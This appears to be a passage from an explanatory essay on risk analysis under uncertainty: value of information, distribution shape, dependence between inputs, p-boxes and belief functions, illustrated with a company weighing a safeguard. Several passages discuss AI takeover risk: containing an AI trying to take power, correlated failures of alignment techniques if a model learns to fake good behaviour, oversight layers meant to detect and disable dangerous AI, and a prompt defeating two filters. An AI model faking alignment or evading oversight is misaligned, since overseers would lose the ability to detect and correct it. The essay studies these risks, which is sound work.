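If each event did the same amount of harm, the company would need to know only the expected number of events. But if the first event closed the business, at a cost of $100 million, the expected loss over ten years would be $65 million with the known risk and $45 million with the uncertain one (ignoring interest). A $50 million safeguard that removed the risk completely would be worth buying only if the risk were the known one. If the company had only a range of 0% to 20% for the yearly risk, it could conclude only that the chance of at least one event in ten years was between 0% and 89%.

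This difference arises because the same unknown risk applies every year. If the risk were randomly redrawn from 0% and 20% each year, the probability of at least one event would again be 65%.

The company could also learn from experience. After ten years without an event, the chance that the yearly risk is 20% would fall from 50% to about 10%, and the average risk for the next year would fall from 10% to about 2%. If the company had known from the start that the risk was 10%, those ten years would not change its estimate.

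### The value of finding out first

The company may be able to investigate before it decides. Suppose its expected annual harm, H, is equally likely to be $1 million or $35 million. The mean is $18 million, close to the log-uniform result. The safeguard costs $2 million and halves H, so buying it without investigating saves an average of $18 million/2 − $2 million = $7 million.

If the company could learn the true value of H first, it would buy only when H was $35 million:

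| True H, in millions of dollars | Saving if it always buys | Saving if it learns H first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 35 | 15.5 | 15.5 |
| Average | 7 | 7.75 |

The information is worth the difference, $0.75 million, so the company should pay at most that much for research, and less for a study that might give the wrong answer.

The mean alone isn't enough to calculate this figure. If H were certain to be $18 million, there would be nothing to learn. If H were equally likely to be $10 million or $26 million, the mean would be the same, and learning which was correct would still be worthless because the company would buy the safeguard in both cases. The research can change the decision only if the possible values of H fall on both sides of the $4 million break-even point.

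The range [1, 35] isn't enough to calculate the figure either. Depending on the probabilities within the range, the information could be worth anything from nothing to about $1.37 million. It is worth the most when the company puts all the probability on the two ends of the range and the mean is exactly $4 million, the point at which the company is indifferent between buying and not buying.

The price also matters. If the safeguard cost $9 million, it would lose $8.5 million when H was $1 million and gain $8.5 million when H was $35 million. Without further information, the company would be indifferent between buying it and not buying it, and learning H would be worth $4.25 million.

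This calculation supports Bates's advice that funders should try to find out whether the world is high-risk or low-risk. Bates suggests that the answer could save trillions of dollars on unnecessary protective measures. He recommends studying whether people could contain an AI that was trying to take power, because this question best separates the low-risk results from the high-risk ones. But even a question that separates the two groups well has little value if researchers can't answer it or if funders would do the same thing whatever the answer.

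The survey also doesn't show how much of the risk funders could change. Respondents who give a 50% chance that containment will fail may be unsure whether containment is technically possible, or they may think a careless developer could build the AI before a careful one does. In the second case, funders might do more good by helping the careful developer than by studying the probability.

### Losses that are not proportional to harm

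The mean is also insufficient if the decision-maker is risk-averse, meaning that large losses count for more than their size in dollars. Suppose the company has $40 million of capital and considers every halving of it equally bad. For simplicity, suppose also that the harm in a year is exactly H and the company pays for all of it. If H is known to be $18 million, the company should pay up to $9 million for the safeguard. If H is equally likely to be $1 million or $35 million, which has the same mean, it should pay up to about $14.7 million, because without the safeguard it has an even chance of ending the year with only $5 million.

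Spread can also make a company less willing to buy the safeguard. Suppose the owners care only about their average loss but can't lose more than the company's capital, which is now $20 million. If H is known to be $18 million, the safeguard reduces their loss from $18 million to $11 million. If H is equally likely to be $1 million or $35 million, they lose an average of $10.5 million without the safeguard and $11 million with it. They would therefore refuse the safeguard, although it saves society as a whole an average of $7 million. Other people would bear any harm above $20 million, so the owners don't count it.

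Even a risk-averse decision-maker can sometimes ignore the spread. If a single disaster would have the same consequences whatever its probability q, the decision-maker can assign one value to the disaster and another to its absence. The expected value is then linear in q, so only the mean of q matters. This applies to an uncertain probability of human extinction if the decision-maker chooses only once. Risk aversion matters when the size of the loss is uncertain.

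The company would then also have to include the aleatory variation that H averages out. In the earlier case where H was only $2 million, a company with $10 million of capital would have an 18% chance of ruin each year, even if it knew H exactly.

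## Assumptions about distribution shape and dependence

The company's mean of $18.1 million depends on its assumptions that each power of ten is equally likely and that the three inputs are independent. Other assumptions consistent with the same bounds give means from less than $3 million to $260 million. Some risk analysts conclude that people who know only bounds should not turn them into probabilities. Bayesians reply that a decision-maker has to judge which values are more likely, and should do so openly.

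### The argument for separate methods

Ferson and Ginzburg (1996), in *Different methods are needed to propagate ignorance and variability*, argued that epistemic and aleatory uncertainty, which they called ignorance and variability, need different calculations. With some steps filled in from Ferson's related papers, the argument runs as follows:

1. Ignorance and variability are different kinds of uncertainty.
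2. A risk analysis should keep the two apart.
3. Analysts commonly do this with second-order Monte Carlo, which draws the unknown constants from one set of distributions and then simulates chance within each draw. This requires a distribution for every unknown constant, even if the analyst knows only its bounds.
4. Bounds do not identify a distribution. Infinitely many fit between them, including one that puts all the probability at either end.
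5. An analyst who picks one of them therefore adds information that the evidence did not supply, and this can make extreme results look rarer than anyone has reason to think.
6. So analysts should use interval arithmetic for ignorance and probability theory for variability.

*What Monte Carlo Methods Cannot Do* (Ferson 1996) gives an example that combines an interval with a probability distribution. Suppose A is an unknown number between 0.2 and 0.3, while B varies from case to case around a median of 5, with a known distribution. The product A × B is below 1 in half of all cases if A is 0.2, but in only about 2% of them if A is 0.3. All we can conclude is that the frequency lies between about 2% and 50%. An analyst who gives A a uniform distribution, in which all values are equally likely, gets a single figure of about 15%, which doesn't show how wide that range is.

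Step 4 is a mathematical fact, and most of the dispute is about whether adding information in step 5 is an error. Ferson argues from a frequentist view of probability, which he thinks risk analysis requires. On that view, a probability of 15% should mean that the event happens in about 15% of cases, and the bounds on A don't support that claim. He concedes that a uniform distribution may be reasonable for representing a single underlying number. The company's success rate p is arguably such a number, so his objection applies less to the company than to someone predicting frequencies.

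In *The Method of Belief Scales as a Means for Dealing with Uncertainty*, a report for the American nuclear weapons laboratory Sandia, Pilch (2005) also warns that using subjective distributions to represent ignorance can produce results that conflict with the available knowledge and may not err on the side of caution. But Pilch notes that not all experts agree with step 2.

### Ten unknown quantities

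Suppose an analyst knows only that each of ten quantities lies between 0 and 1. Their sum is in [0, 10] by interval arithmetic. If the analyst instead treats them as independent and uniform, the sum has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of √(10/12), or about 0.91. It then lies between about 3.2 and 6.8 with 95% probability. These assumptions give nearly two thirds of the possible range a combined probability of only 5%, though the analyst has no evidence against those values.

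Adding unknown quantities makes the result look even more certain. The 95% range covers 36% of the possible range with ten quantities, but only about 11% with 100. Ferson (2014) used the same effect in *Uncertainty*, a presentation to an American advisory board on biosecurity, to ask what could justify such confidence.

Most of the narrowing comes from assuming independence, which lets high values cancel out low ones. If the same biased instrument had measured all ten quantities, they might all be 0.9 and add up to 9. Under independence, the probability of a total of 9 or more is about one in 3.6 million. If the analyst instead assumed that all ten quantities were equal to a single uniformly distributed number, the 95% range for the total would be 0.25 to 9.75.

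The mean of the sum is 5 however the quantities are related, so if a decision depended only on the expected total, the analyst could ignore dependence and consider only the shape of each distribution. The company can't ignore dependence, because H is a product, and both shape and dependence change its mean.

### Why a uniform distribution is not neutral

The usual argument for a uniform distribution is the principle of insufficient reason, which goes back to Laplace. An analyst who knows only the bounds has no reason to believe that some values are more likely than others, as any other distribution would imply. The maximum entropy criterion generalises this principle. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, and the criterion selects the distribution with the highest entropy among those that fit everything the analyst knows. If the analyst knows only the bounds, that is the uniform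 distribution.

In *Whereof one cannot speak*, Ferson, Ginzburg and Akçakaya object to treating unknown probabilities as equal, because someone who doesn't know the probabilities has no reason to believe they are equal.

The mean under a uniform distribution also depends on how the analyst describes the quantity. The company could state the success rate as the number of attempts needed per success, which lies between 10 and 1,000. Both descriptions are natural and have equivalent bounds, but the mean success rate is 5.05% if the success rate is uniform and 0.47% if the number of attempts per success is uniform.

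The same problem arises when an analyst combines inputs. Ferson asked an email list of risk analysts for the product of two numbers, one between 0.2 and 0.4 and the other between 0.3 and 0.5, with nothing else known. About two thirds of the 55 who replied gave the interval [0.06, 0.2]. Almost a third wanted a probabilistic calculation, mostly with uniform inputs, which makes central values of the product more likely than extreme ones. Two people proposed a uniform distribution for the product itself. The last two approaches conflict because the product of two independent uniform quantities isn't uniform. For the company, the mean of H is $140 million if the inputs are uniform and $500 million if H itself is uniform.

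### How the shape changes the decision

Keeping the company's bounds fixed and treating the inputs as independent allows a direct comparison of distribution shapes. The triangular and PERT distributions also need a most likely value for each input. The staff's earlier figures of 30 attempts, a success rate of 0.01 and $10 million of harm per success can serve as these values.

| Shape | Mean N | Mean p | Mean D, in millions of dollars | Mean H, in millions of dollars | Safeguard at $2 million | Safeguard at $20 million |
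|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-uniform | 39.1 | 0.0215 | 21.5 | 18.1 | Buy | Do not buy |
| PERT | 38.3 | 0.0235 | 23.5 | 21.2 | Buy | Do not buy |
| Triangular | 46.7 | 0.037 | 37 | 63.9 | Buy | Buy |
| Uniform | 55 | 0.0505 | 50.5 | 140.3 | Buy | Buy |

If the safeguard costs $2 million, it is worth buying when the mean of H is above $4 million, which is true under all four shapes. If it costs $20 million, the break-even point is $40 million, and the mean of H exceeds that under only some of the shapes.

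The PERT and triangular rows use the same lowest, most likely and highest values, but their means differ by a factor of three. The PERT formula gives the most likely value four times the weight of each bound, while the triangular formula weights all three values equally. Using the triangular formula instead of PERT raises the means of p and D by a factor of about 1.6 each and the mean of N by about 1.2, and the company multiplies p, N and D together. In a model with many factors, a small change in the assumed shape of each distribution can therefore change the final estimate substantially.

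Four common shapes all support buying the safeguard at $2 million, but other assumptions can reverse that decision. The company could describe attempts by the time between them and treat that time as uniform from 0.01 to 0.1 years. If it also treated the number of attempts per success as uniform and kept the log-uniform distribution for damage, the mean of H would be $2.6 million, and it should refuse the safeguard even at $2 million.

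### Inputs that rise and fall together

The inputs may also be related. Skilled attackers might succeed more often and do more damage, which would make p and D high together. But small businesses might be easy to break into and have little to lose, which would make p high when D is low.

To model a perfect positive relationship, the company can use one random number u for all three inputs in each draw instead of three separate ones. With the log-uniform distributions,

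H = 0.01 × 100,000^u

This makes H log-uniform between $0.01 million and $1,000 million, with a mean of 999.99 / ln(100,000) = $86.9 million. Each input has the same distribution as before, but the mean is almost five times as high because the worst values now occur together.

| How the log-uniform inputs are related | Mean H, in millions of dollars | Safeguard at $2 million | Safeguard at $20 million |
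|---|---|---|---|
| D falls as p rises, N independent | 3.9 | Do not buy | Do not buy |
| All independent | 18.1 | Buy | Do not buy |
| D rises with p, N independent | 42.4 | Buy | Buy |
| All rise together | 86.9 | Buy | Buy |

In the first row, the product p × D is always 0.1, so the mean of H is 39.1 × 0.1, or $3.91 million, just below the $4 million needed to justify the cheaper safeguard. No relationship between the inputs could lower the mean much further, because the mean of a positive quantity is at least its geometric mean, which for H is $3.2 million however the inputs are related. The upper limit also depends on the shapes of the distributions. If the inputs were uniform instead of log-uniform and all rose together, the mean would be $260 million.

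Analysts often describe dependence with a correlation coefficient, a number from −1 to 1. If they also know the mean and standard deviation of each of two inputs, they can calculate the mean of the inputs' product. With three inputs, as in H, the correlations between pairs are no longer enough to calculate that mean. Even with two inputs, the correlation doesn't determine the probability of extreme results.

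Ferson gives an example in which two quantities have known distributions and the analyst wants the chance that their product exceeds 14. The chance is 6.5% if the quantities are independent and about 13% if they rise together perfectly. If nothing is known about their relationship, it could be anywhere from 0 to 25%. It can exceed 13% because another relationship can put more of the products just above 14 than perfect correlation does. An analyst who tried every correlation from −1 to 1 in a standard simulation could therefore miss the highest risk.

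### When two safeguards fail together

Dependence matters most when harm requires several protections to fail at once. Suppose the company has two safeguards that each fail 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, both fail 1% × 1% = 0.01% of the time.

If the company doesn't know how the failures are related, it can still put bounds on their joint probability. Let A be a failure of the first safeguard and B a failure of the second. Whenever both fail, A has happened and B has happened, so the joint probability can't be greater than P(A) or P(B). For the lower bound, the company can use the rule

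P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

The left side can't exceed 1, so P(A and B) must be at least P(A) + P(B) − 1. It also can't be negative. Together these give

max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B))

If two safeguards each fail 1% of the time, the probability that both fail lies between 0 and 1%, a range known as the Fréchet bounds. It is 0 if the second safeguard always works when the first one fails, and 1% if they always fail together. Assuming independence gives 0.01%, which could be 100 times too low.

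The chance that at least one safeguard fails is much less sensitive to dependence between the failures. It lies between 1% and 2%, and is 1.99% if the failures are independent. So an analyst can often ignore dependence between rare events when any one of them is enough to cause harm, but not when harm requires all of them.

Even a modest shared weakness can account for most of the joint risk. If a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from the same cause, such as a prompt that defeats both filters, the chance that both fail together rises from 0.01% to about 0.11%.

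Suppose that a failure of every safeguard in any year would cost $1 billion, and that the company already has the first safeguard. Its expected loss is $10 million a year. Adding the second would save $9.9 million a year if failures were independent, but could save anything from nothing to $10 million if the dependence between them is unknown. At a price of $2 million, the second safeguard is worth buying if the joint probability of failure is below 0.8%, which means it must fail in fewer than 80% of the years in which the first one does. Engineers who know how both safeguards work may be able to judge whether it does without estimating the dependence precisely.

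### Layered defences against advanced AI

AI developers increasingly rely on "defence in depth", using several imperfect protections so that one can work when another fails. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compare ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time with a single technique that fails 1% of the time. If the ten are independent, the probability that they all fail is one in 10 billion. If they are perfectly correlated, it is 10%, ten times the single technique's failure rate.

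Dung and Mai then examined seven techniques for making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and seven conditions that might defeat them. Three of the cheapest techniques share almost all their weaknesses. They train a model on ratings from people, on ratings from another AI, or on supervision from a weaker AI. All three could fail, for example, if a model learned early in training to fake good behaviour. By contrast, they found that debates between AI systems and direct changes to a model's internal representations had mostly different weaknesses. Dung and Mai therefore argue that developers should often prefer a technique with different weaknesses to one that is more reliable but fails under the same conditions as the others.

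The paper calls its analysis exploratory and doesn't estimate how likely each condition is. Two techniques could share six weaknesses that almost never occur, or one that occurs often. The analysis therefore gives good reason to doubt the figure of one in 10 billion, but it can't provide another estimate to replace it.

The same question arises in arguments about human extinction. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, describe four ways in which humanity might survive advanced AI:

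- Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the necessary research.
- Alignment: powerful AI systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable dangerous systems.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. Writing T, C, A and O for the four layers, and using "|" to mean "given that", the probability is

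P(doom) = P(T fails) × P(C fails | T fails) × P(A fails | T and C fail) × P(O fails | T, C and A fail)

If each of the four probabilities is 50%, their product is 6.25%. Multiplying them doesn't assume independence, because each probability already takes the earlier failures into account. But an estimator who considers each layer separately and says "50%" has not accounted for the earlier failures. If those separate estimates are all 50%, the probability that all four layers fail could be anywhere from 0 to 50%.

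Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, a commentary on this argument, accepts the formula but disputes the 50% for oversight. People would probably use AI to oversee powerful AI, and that works only if the overseeing AI is aligned. Grossi therefore splits oversight into methods that depend on alignment and methods that don't, and gives each half of the original 50%. If alignment has failed, only the second kind can work, so oversight has a 25% chance of success and a 75% chance of failure:

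0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 9.4%

This is one and a half times the original estimate. Grossi also considers oversight that depends on a research ban. If there are three equally likely kinds, and only one could survive the earlier failures, the risk rises to 10.4%.

Grossi's general point about dependence is sound, but the new figures are no better supported than the old one. They come from the principle of insufficient reason, which assigns equal probability to each listed possibility. Grossi acknowledges that the principle is controversial, and the figures it gives depend on how many kinds of oversight someone lists. The figures are also inconsistent. Grossi says successful alignment would guarantee AI-based oversight, so if alignment has a 50% chance of success, AI-based oversight must have at least a 50% chance. The equal split gives it only 25%.

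Grossi shows that the same principle can also lower the estimate. Adding a fifth layer for survival stories that nobody has thought of, with a 50% chance of success, halves the risk to 3.1%. If that layer contained four separate stories with a 50% chance each, the risk would be 0.4%. *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe* (2025), another commentary, similarly argues that the original method may overestimate the risk by overlooking stories such as a world with many different superhuman AI systems. These ways of dividing up the same ignorance produce estimates from 0.4% to 10.4%. Grossi concludes that there is no sensible basis for giving the unknown stories a number or even a range.

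Attempts to strengthen one layer can also weaken another. Grossi imagines that an accident leads governments to cut AI research, but someone later builds a powerful system anyway. Safety researchers would have fallen behind by then, so oversight would be more likely to fail. A government deciding whether to attempt a ban would therefore need to revise the probabilities for the other three layers as well as the one for the ban.

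### The Bayesian reply

Bayesians treat probabilities as degrees of belief, so they reject the idea that probability can't represent ignorance. In 2002, Sandia held a workshop that used challenge problems to compare ways of handling epistemic uncertainty. O'Hagan and Oakley (2004) responded that probability is the only logical way to represent uncertainty. They also argued that the information in the problems was unlike what experts can realistically give.

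That second argument applies to the company's bounds. Staff who can say that the success rate is between 0.1% and 10% must know something about attackers and defences. They may be able to say whether 9% is as plausible as 1%, and whether easier attacks attract more people. A company that reports only the bounds discards this information about shape and dependence. Ferson partly agrees, describing interval analysis as "saying less than you know", though he also describes probability as "saying more than you know".

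A Bayesian can also accept that the narrow range for the ten quantities is absurd and still use probability. The mistake was to treat the quantities as independent without believing that they were. If the analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that the ten are independent and a 50% chance that they all equal the same unknown number, the 95% range for the sum widens from 3.2–6.8 to 0.5–9.5.

The company could use a simple hierarchical prior, a distribution that includes uncertainty about the model itself, for the shapes of its inputs. If it considered the four shapes in the earlier table equally credible, the mean of H would be (18.1 + 21.2 + 63.9 + 140.3) / 4 = $60.9 million, and it should buy the safeguard even at $20 million. Oakley and O'Hagan (2007) also treat the shape as uncertain when they work with expert estimates. They argue that a few statements from an expert never identify one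 distribution, and that the usual practice of fitting a convenient curve ignores all the others that match.

Sceptics can answer that the company has no more evidence for giving each shape a weight of 25% than it had for choosing one of them. *Interval Monte Carlo as an Alternative to Second-Order Sampling*, a study of ecological risk, also found that second-order methods can underestimate the upper bound on the risk of a population's decline when many parameters are uncertain. The reason may be the same as with the ten quantities, since independent draws rarely put every parameter near its worst value at once. But a hierarchical prior makes the disputed judgement visible, so someone who thinks 25% is too much for the uniform distribution can change it and recalculate.

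The company can then use sensitivity analysis, recalculating H under different assumptions to see which ones change the decision. At $2 million, for example, it could set aside the choice among the four common shapes and focus on whether damage falls as the success rate rises. Ferson and colleagues object that the number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable. Four possible shapes for each of three inputs make 64 combinations, but ten inputs make over a million, even without varying the dependence. They prefer to calculate bounds that cover all the distributions at once, using methods that the next section describes.

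The Bayesian's strongest argument is that a company that refuses to weight the values must still decide whether to buy the $20 million safeguard. If it cares only about expected cost, not buying is right only if the mean of H is below $40 million. A company that doesn't buy because "the evidence is insufficient" therefore acts as if it believed the mean was below $40 million, but without having to defend that belief. Likewise, a company that always buys when the bounds allow a disaster acts as if it believed the mean was above $40 million, also without having to defend it.

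This doesn't show that the company must have precise probabilities. Lohn (2026) argues in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* that policymakers and risk analysts have other tools when evidence about AI catastrophes is thin. A company could also deliberately choose a rule that doesn't minimise expected cost. A public authority has more reason than a single company to worry about frequencies. If a regulator used uniform distributions for hundreds of AI systems whose true success rates were mostly near the bottom of their ranges, it would repeatedly overestimate the harm.

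A reasonable compromise is to use probabilities but show what supports them. Wilson and colleagues recommend that assessors describe the knowledge behind any estimate of uncertainty and how strong that knowledge is. The company could report that its log-uniform inputs give a mean of $18.1 million if they are independent and $86.9 million if they rise together. Assuming one of these cases is true, it should buy the safeguard at $20 million if it thinks the probability that the inputs rise together is above 32%. Staff can debate that probability more easily than a complete joint distribution, which is much harder to obtain. O'Hagan favours formal procedures for eliciting expert judgement but acknowledges that joint distributions are still a challenge for all the leading ones.

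## Bounds on probabilities: p-boxes, credal sets and belief functions

The company's staff may know something about probabilities without knowing a whole distribution. For instance, they might be confident that H has at most a 30% chance of exceeding $10 million. A bare interval can't express that information, and specifying a single distribution would require many more such statements. Several methods use such partial information to calculate bounds on probabilities and averages. Sometimes one statement is enough to determine whether the company should buy the safeguard.

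### P-boxes, credal sets and expectations

A cumulative distribution function, F(x), gives the probability that a quantity is x or less. A probability box, or p-box, consists of an upper and a lower bound on this function and includes every distribution that stays between them. It therefore bounds both probabilities and percentiles. In an example from Ferson (2007), *Rough but ready tools for calculations under variability and uncertainty*, the probability that the quantity is 15 or less is between 0 and 25%, and the 95th percentile is between 40 and 70.

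A bare interval and a single distribution are the two extreme cases of a p-box. If the company knows only that H is in [0.01, 1000], then F is 0 below 0.01, reaches 1 by 1,000, and can rise in any way in between. If the company adopts the log-uniform distribution, the upper and lower bounds on F coincide. *Sensitivity in Risk Analyses with Uncertain Numbers* (Ferson and Tucker, 2006) states that p-box calculations agree with interval arithmetic when the inputs are ranges, and with Monte Carlo results when the analyst knows the input distributions and their dependence exactly.

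A credal set is the set of all probability distributions that the evidence leaves open. Every p-box describes a credal set, but p-boxes can't describe some credal sets exactly. Suppose the company knows that H is either $1 million or $35 million. Its credal set contains only distributions over those two values, but the narrowest p-box that covers them also includes a distribution in which H is certain to be $20 million. Ferson and Tucker acknowledge that p-boxes often include distributions that an expert would reject as "quite far-fetched".

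A decision about expected harm depends on the lower and upper expectations, which are the smallest and largest means of H over the credal set. These are $10,000 and $1 billion for the bare interval, and both are $18.1 million for the log-uniform distribution with independent inputs. Because the safeguard halves H, the company should buy it if it costs less than half the lower expectation and refuse if it costs more than half the upper expectation. Between those prices, some distributions in the credal set favour buying and others favour refusing.

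### Adding evidence to the company's range

Suppose the company learns that H has at most a 30% chance of exceeding $10 million. The largest mean comes from putting 30% of the probability on the maximum, $1 billion, and the other 70% on exactly $10 million:

upper expectation = 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 1000 = 307

If H also has at most a 5% chance of exceeding $100 million, only 5% of the probability can go on the maximum, and the next 25% can go no higher than $100 million:

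upper expectation = 0.7 × 10 + 0.25 × 100 + 0.05 × 1000 = 82

These two caps reduce the upper expectation by more than 90%, but they leave the lower expectation at $10,000, because H could still be exactly that amount for certain. The caps can therefore justify rejecting an expensive safeguard, but they can't justify buying one.

To justify buying, the company needs a minimum probability of serious harm. Suppose that, instead of the caps, it has evidence of at least a 40% chance that H is $10 million or more. The smallest mean puts 40% of the probability on exactly $10 million and the rest on the minimum:

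lower expectation = 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0.01 = 4.006

This is just above the $4 million break-even point, so the company should buy the safeguard at $2 million. It doesn't need to know the shape of the distribution or how the inputs are related. A minimum chance of 39% would not quite be enough. A minimum chance of only 4% that H is at least $100 million would also justify buying, because it gives a lower expectation of $4.01 million. Staff who can't agree on a distribution might still agree on whether that chance is at least 4%.

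| What the company knows about H | Lower expectation, in millions of dollars | Upper expectation, in millions of dollars | Buy at prices below | Refuse at prices above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range only | 0.01 | 1,000 | $5,000 | $500 million |
| At most 30% chance of exceeding 10 | 0.01 | 307 | $5,000 | $153.5 million |
| Also at most 5% chance of exceeding 100 | 0.01 | 82 | $5,000 | $41 million |
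| Instead, at least 40% chance of 10 or more | 4.006 | 1,000 | $2.003 million | $500 million |
| Log-uniform inputs, dependence unknown | at least 3.2 | 86.9 | $1.6 million | $43 million |
| Log-uniform inputs, independent | 18.1 | 18.1 | $9 million | $9 million |

The fifth row shows a credal set that p-boxes on the individual inputs can't express by themselves. The company accepts one distribution for each input but allows every possible relationship among the three inputs. The upper expectation is the mean when all three rise together, and the lower expectation can't fall below the geometric mean of H.

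The upper expectation of 307 depends heavily on the maximum value of H. With the same 30% cap, it would rise to 607 if H could reach $2 billion, and it would be infinite if H had no maximum. The lower expectation of 4.006 would not change. So if the company has underestimated the worst case, evidence that justifies buying remains valid, but evidence that justifies refusing may not.

Other kinds of information also narrow a p-box. Ferson shows p-boxes built from a minimum and a maximum plus a median, a mode or a mean. Suppose damage per success is between $1 million and $100 million, with a median of $10 million. Half the probability is between $1 million and $10 million and the other half between $10 million and $100 million, so the mean is between $5.5 million and $55 million. The same bounds apply if the distribution instead has a single peak at $10 million. The fuzzy triangle also gave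 these bounds, but the p-box doesn't require the company to choose degrees of membership.

### Calculating with probabilities attached to intervals

To calculate with p-boxes, an analyst can cut each p-box into intervals and attach a probability to each interval. The analyst then combines every interval for one input with every interval for the next, using interval arithmetic to find the ends of each resulting interval. If the inputs are independent, the probability of each result is the product of the probabilities of the intervals that were combined.

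The expert who gave nested ranges for the company's success rate has already supplied such a list, with probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%. Suppose the company combines it with its bare ranges for attempts and damage:

| Probability | Success rate | H, in millions of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | [0.005, 0.02] | [0.05, 200] |
| 40% | [0.002, 0.05] | [0.02, 500] |
| 10% | [0.001, 0.1] | [0.01, 1000] |

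Averaging the lower ends and then the upper ends gives an expected value of H between $0.034 million and $400 million. These bounds hold however the inputs are related, because the ranges for attempts and damage apply in every case. They are far too wide to settle the decision at $2 million, because two of the inputs have no probabilities attached.

One of Ferson's examples shows how useful a little more information can be. It estimates a hazard quotient (dose divided by tolerable dose) for hunters in Massachusetts and Connecticut who eat waterfowl contaminated with PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals. For meals per year and grams per meal, Ferson used only a minimum, maximum, mean and standard deviation. The PCB concentration was an interval, and body weight had a full distribution.

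The quotient ranged from 0.01 to 1,230, which is slightly wider than the company's range for H. But its mean was between 3.8 and 31, so the average dose was at least 3.8 times the tolerable dose. The range alone could not have shown whether the average dose was above or below the tolerable one.

### Combining fuzzy intervals and distributions

Analysts sometimes have good data on one input and only rough judgements about another. *Joint propagation and exploitation of probabilistic and possibilistic information in risk assessment* proposes a hybrid method for such cases, with probability distributions for random variability and possibility distributions, the basis of fuzzy intervals, for imprecise knowledge. In *Comparing methods for joint objective and subjective uncertainty propagation*, Baudrit and Dubois (2005) compare four ways of combining the two on an example from risk assessment.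 *Probability and possibility based representations of uncertainty in fault tree analysis* applies a hybrid calculation to a simple fault tree, partly because experts may be reluctant to state precise probabilities.

In a typical hybrid calculation, a computer draws values for the random inputs, as in Monte Carlo propagation. For each draw, it does fuzzy arithmetic on the remaining inputs. This produces many fuzzy intervals, and averaging their ends gives lower and upper expectations.

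Suppose good records support the log-uniform distribution for the number of attempts, with its mean of 39.1, but the company's staff still describe the success rate and the damage per success as fuzzy triangles. Suppose also that the number of attempts is independent of the other two inputs. The method used earlier for H puts the mean of the success rate times the damage per success between $37,000 and $3.7 million. Multiplying by 39.1 gives an expected H between $1.4 million and $145 million.

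| Method | Attempts | Success rate and damage | Expected H, in millions of dollars | Decision at $2 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy | Fuzzy triangle | Fuzzy triangles | [0.9, 298] | Undecided |
| Hybrid | Log-uniform distribution | Fuzzy triangles | [1.4, 145] | Undecided |
| Probabilistic | Log-uniform distribution | Independent triangular distributions | 53.5 | Buy |

The hybrid range is about half as wide as the fuzzy one, but the narrower range is justified only if the company's records support the distribution. The probabilistic method gives a decision because it treats the triangles as probability densities, which the staff's judgements did not justify. The hybrid method doesn't treat them that way, but it leaves the choice at $2 million undecided.

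### Whether the calculations are too expensive

Murray and colleagues decided against using methods that bound probabilities in SaferAI's risk models, partly because "inference and model comparison can be computationally demanding". The strength of this objection depends on what the analyst wants to calculate.

Ferson describes p-box calculations as faster than Monte Carlo. Ferson and Tucker claim only that, for many risk models of moderate size, p-boxes can be faster than a thorough sensitivity analysis by traditional methods. They explain that bounds guaranteed to contain the answer are often easy to compute, but that the tightest possible bounds can be hard to compute, especially when an uncertain quantity appears several times in the calculation. If the model is a "black box", a program whose internal steps the analyst can't see, p-box methods have to rely on sampling, and their bounds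 are no longer guaranteed to contain the answer.

SaferAI's formula is easy to compute with p-boxes because it is mostly a product of separate factors. Suppose a model has ten attack steps and three other independent factors, and the analyst cuts the p-box for each one into 100 intervals. The analyst can multiply two factors, merge the 10,000 resulting intervals into 100 slightly wider ones, and then multiply by the next factor, continuing until all 13 are included. This takes 12 × 10,000 = 120,000 interval multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do quickly, whereas combining all 13 factors at once would produce 10²⁶ intervals.

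More complicated models need not be slow either. Dang and colleagues' fuzzy fault tree method takes only seconds for trees with hundreds of nodes. However, it works only if making a component more likely to fail never makes the whole system safer. It also doesn't update a network on new evidence, which SaferAI wanted its models to do. Computing time is therefore a plausible reason not to use bounds for updating, but a weak reason not to use them to check the mean of a product.

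SaferAI would have had a bigger problem with missing information. Its experts gave a range and their confidence in it. If an expert is 80% confident that a success rate is between 0.001 and 0.1, the other 20% of the probability could be anywhere from 0 to 1:

lower expectation = 0.8 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.0008

upper expectation = 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.28

Damage has no natural maximum, so the same 80% confidence leaves its upper expectation infinite. SaferAI obtained a finite mean by fitting a curve, which added a limit that the experts had not given.

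### Belief, plausibility and a half-seen die

Evidence theory, also called Dempster–Shafer theory, assigns probability to sets of outcomes as well as to single outcomes. The belief in a claim is the total probability assigned to sets that guarantee it. The claim's plausibility is the total assigned to sets compatible with it. Plausibility equals 1 minus the belief that the claim is false.

Lohn introduces these ideas to AI policymakers in his brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. He imagines a six-sided die on which someone has seen only three faces. One has a star and two are blank, and the three unseen faces could be either. At least one face has a star, so the belief in rolling a star is 1/6, and at most four do, so the plausibility is 4/6. A bet that pays $600 on a star is therefore worth between $100 and $400 on average.

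Lohn says that someone asked for a probability might reasonably answer 1/3, since one of the three visible faces has a star. That answer assumes that the unseen faces resemble the visible ones. The assumption may be sensible for a die, but the visible faces don't show that it is true.

He summarises such a state of knowledge as a triplet [C, N, I], where C is the certainty that the event will happen, N is the certainty that it won't, and I is ignorance. The three add up to 1. The die's triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief is C, and plausibility is C + I.

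Lohn uses triplets to look for the source of disagreements about AI risk. In one study, a group of sceptics put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 0.1%, and a more concerned group put it at 25%. Under Lohn's formula for probability (tested below on another triplet), the sceptics could hold [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. Both groups would have the same belief in catastrophe and differ only about the evidence against it and how much they don't know. Lohn doesn't claim that the groups thought this, and their stated arguments suggest that they also differed in belief. He recommends asking experts directly how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one.

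### Two rules for combining experts

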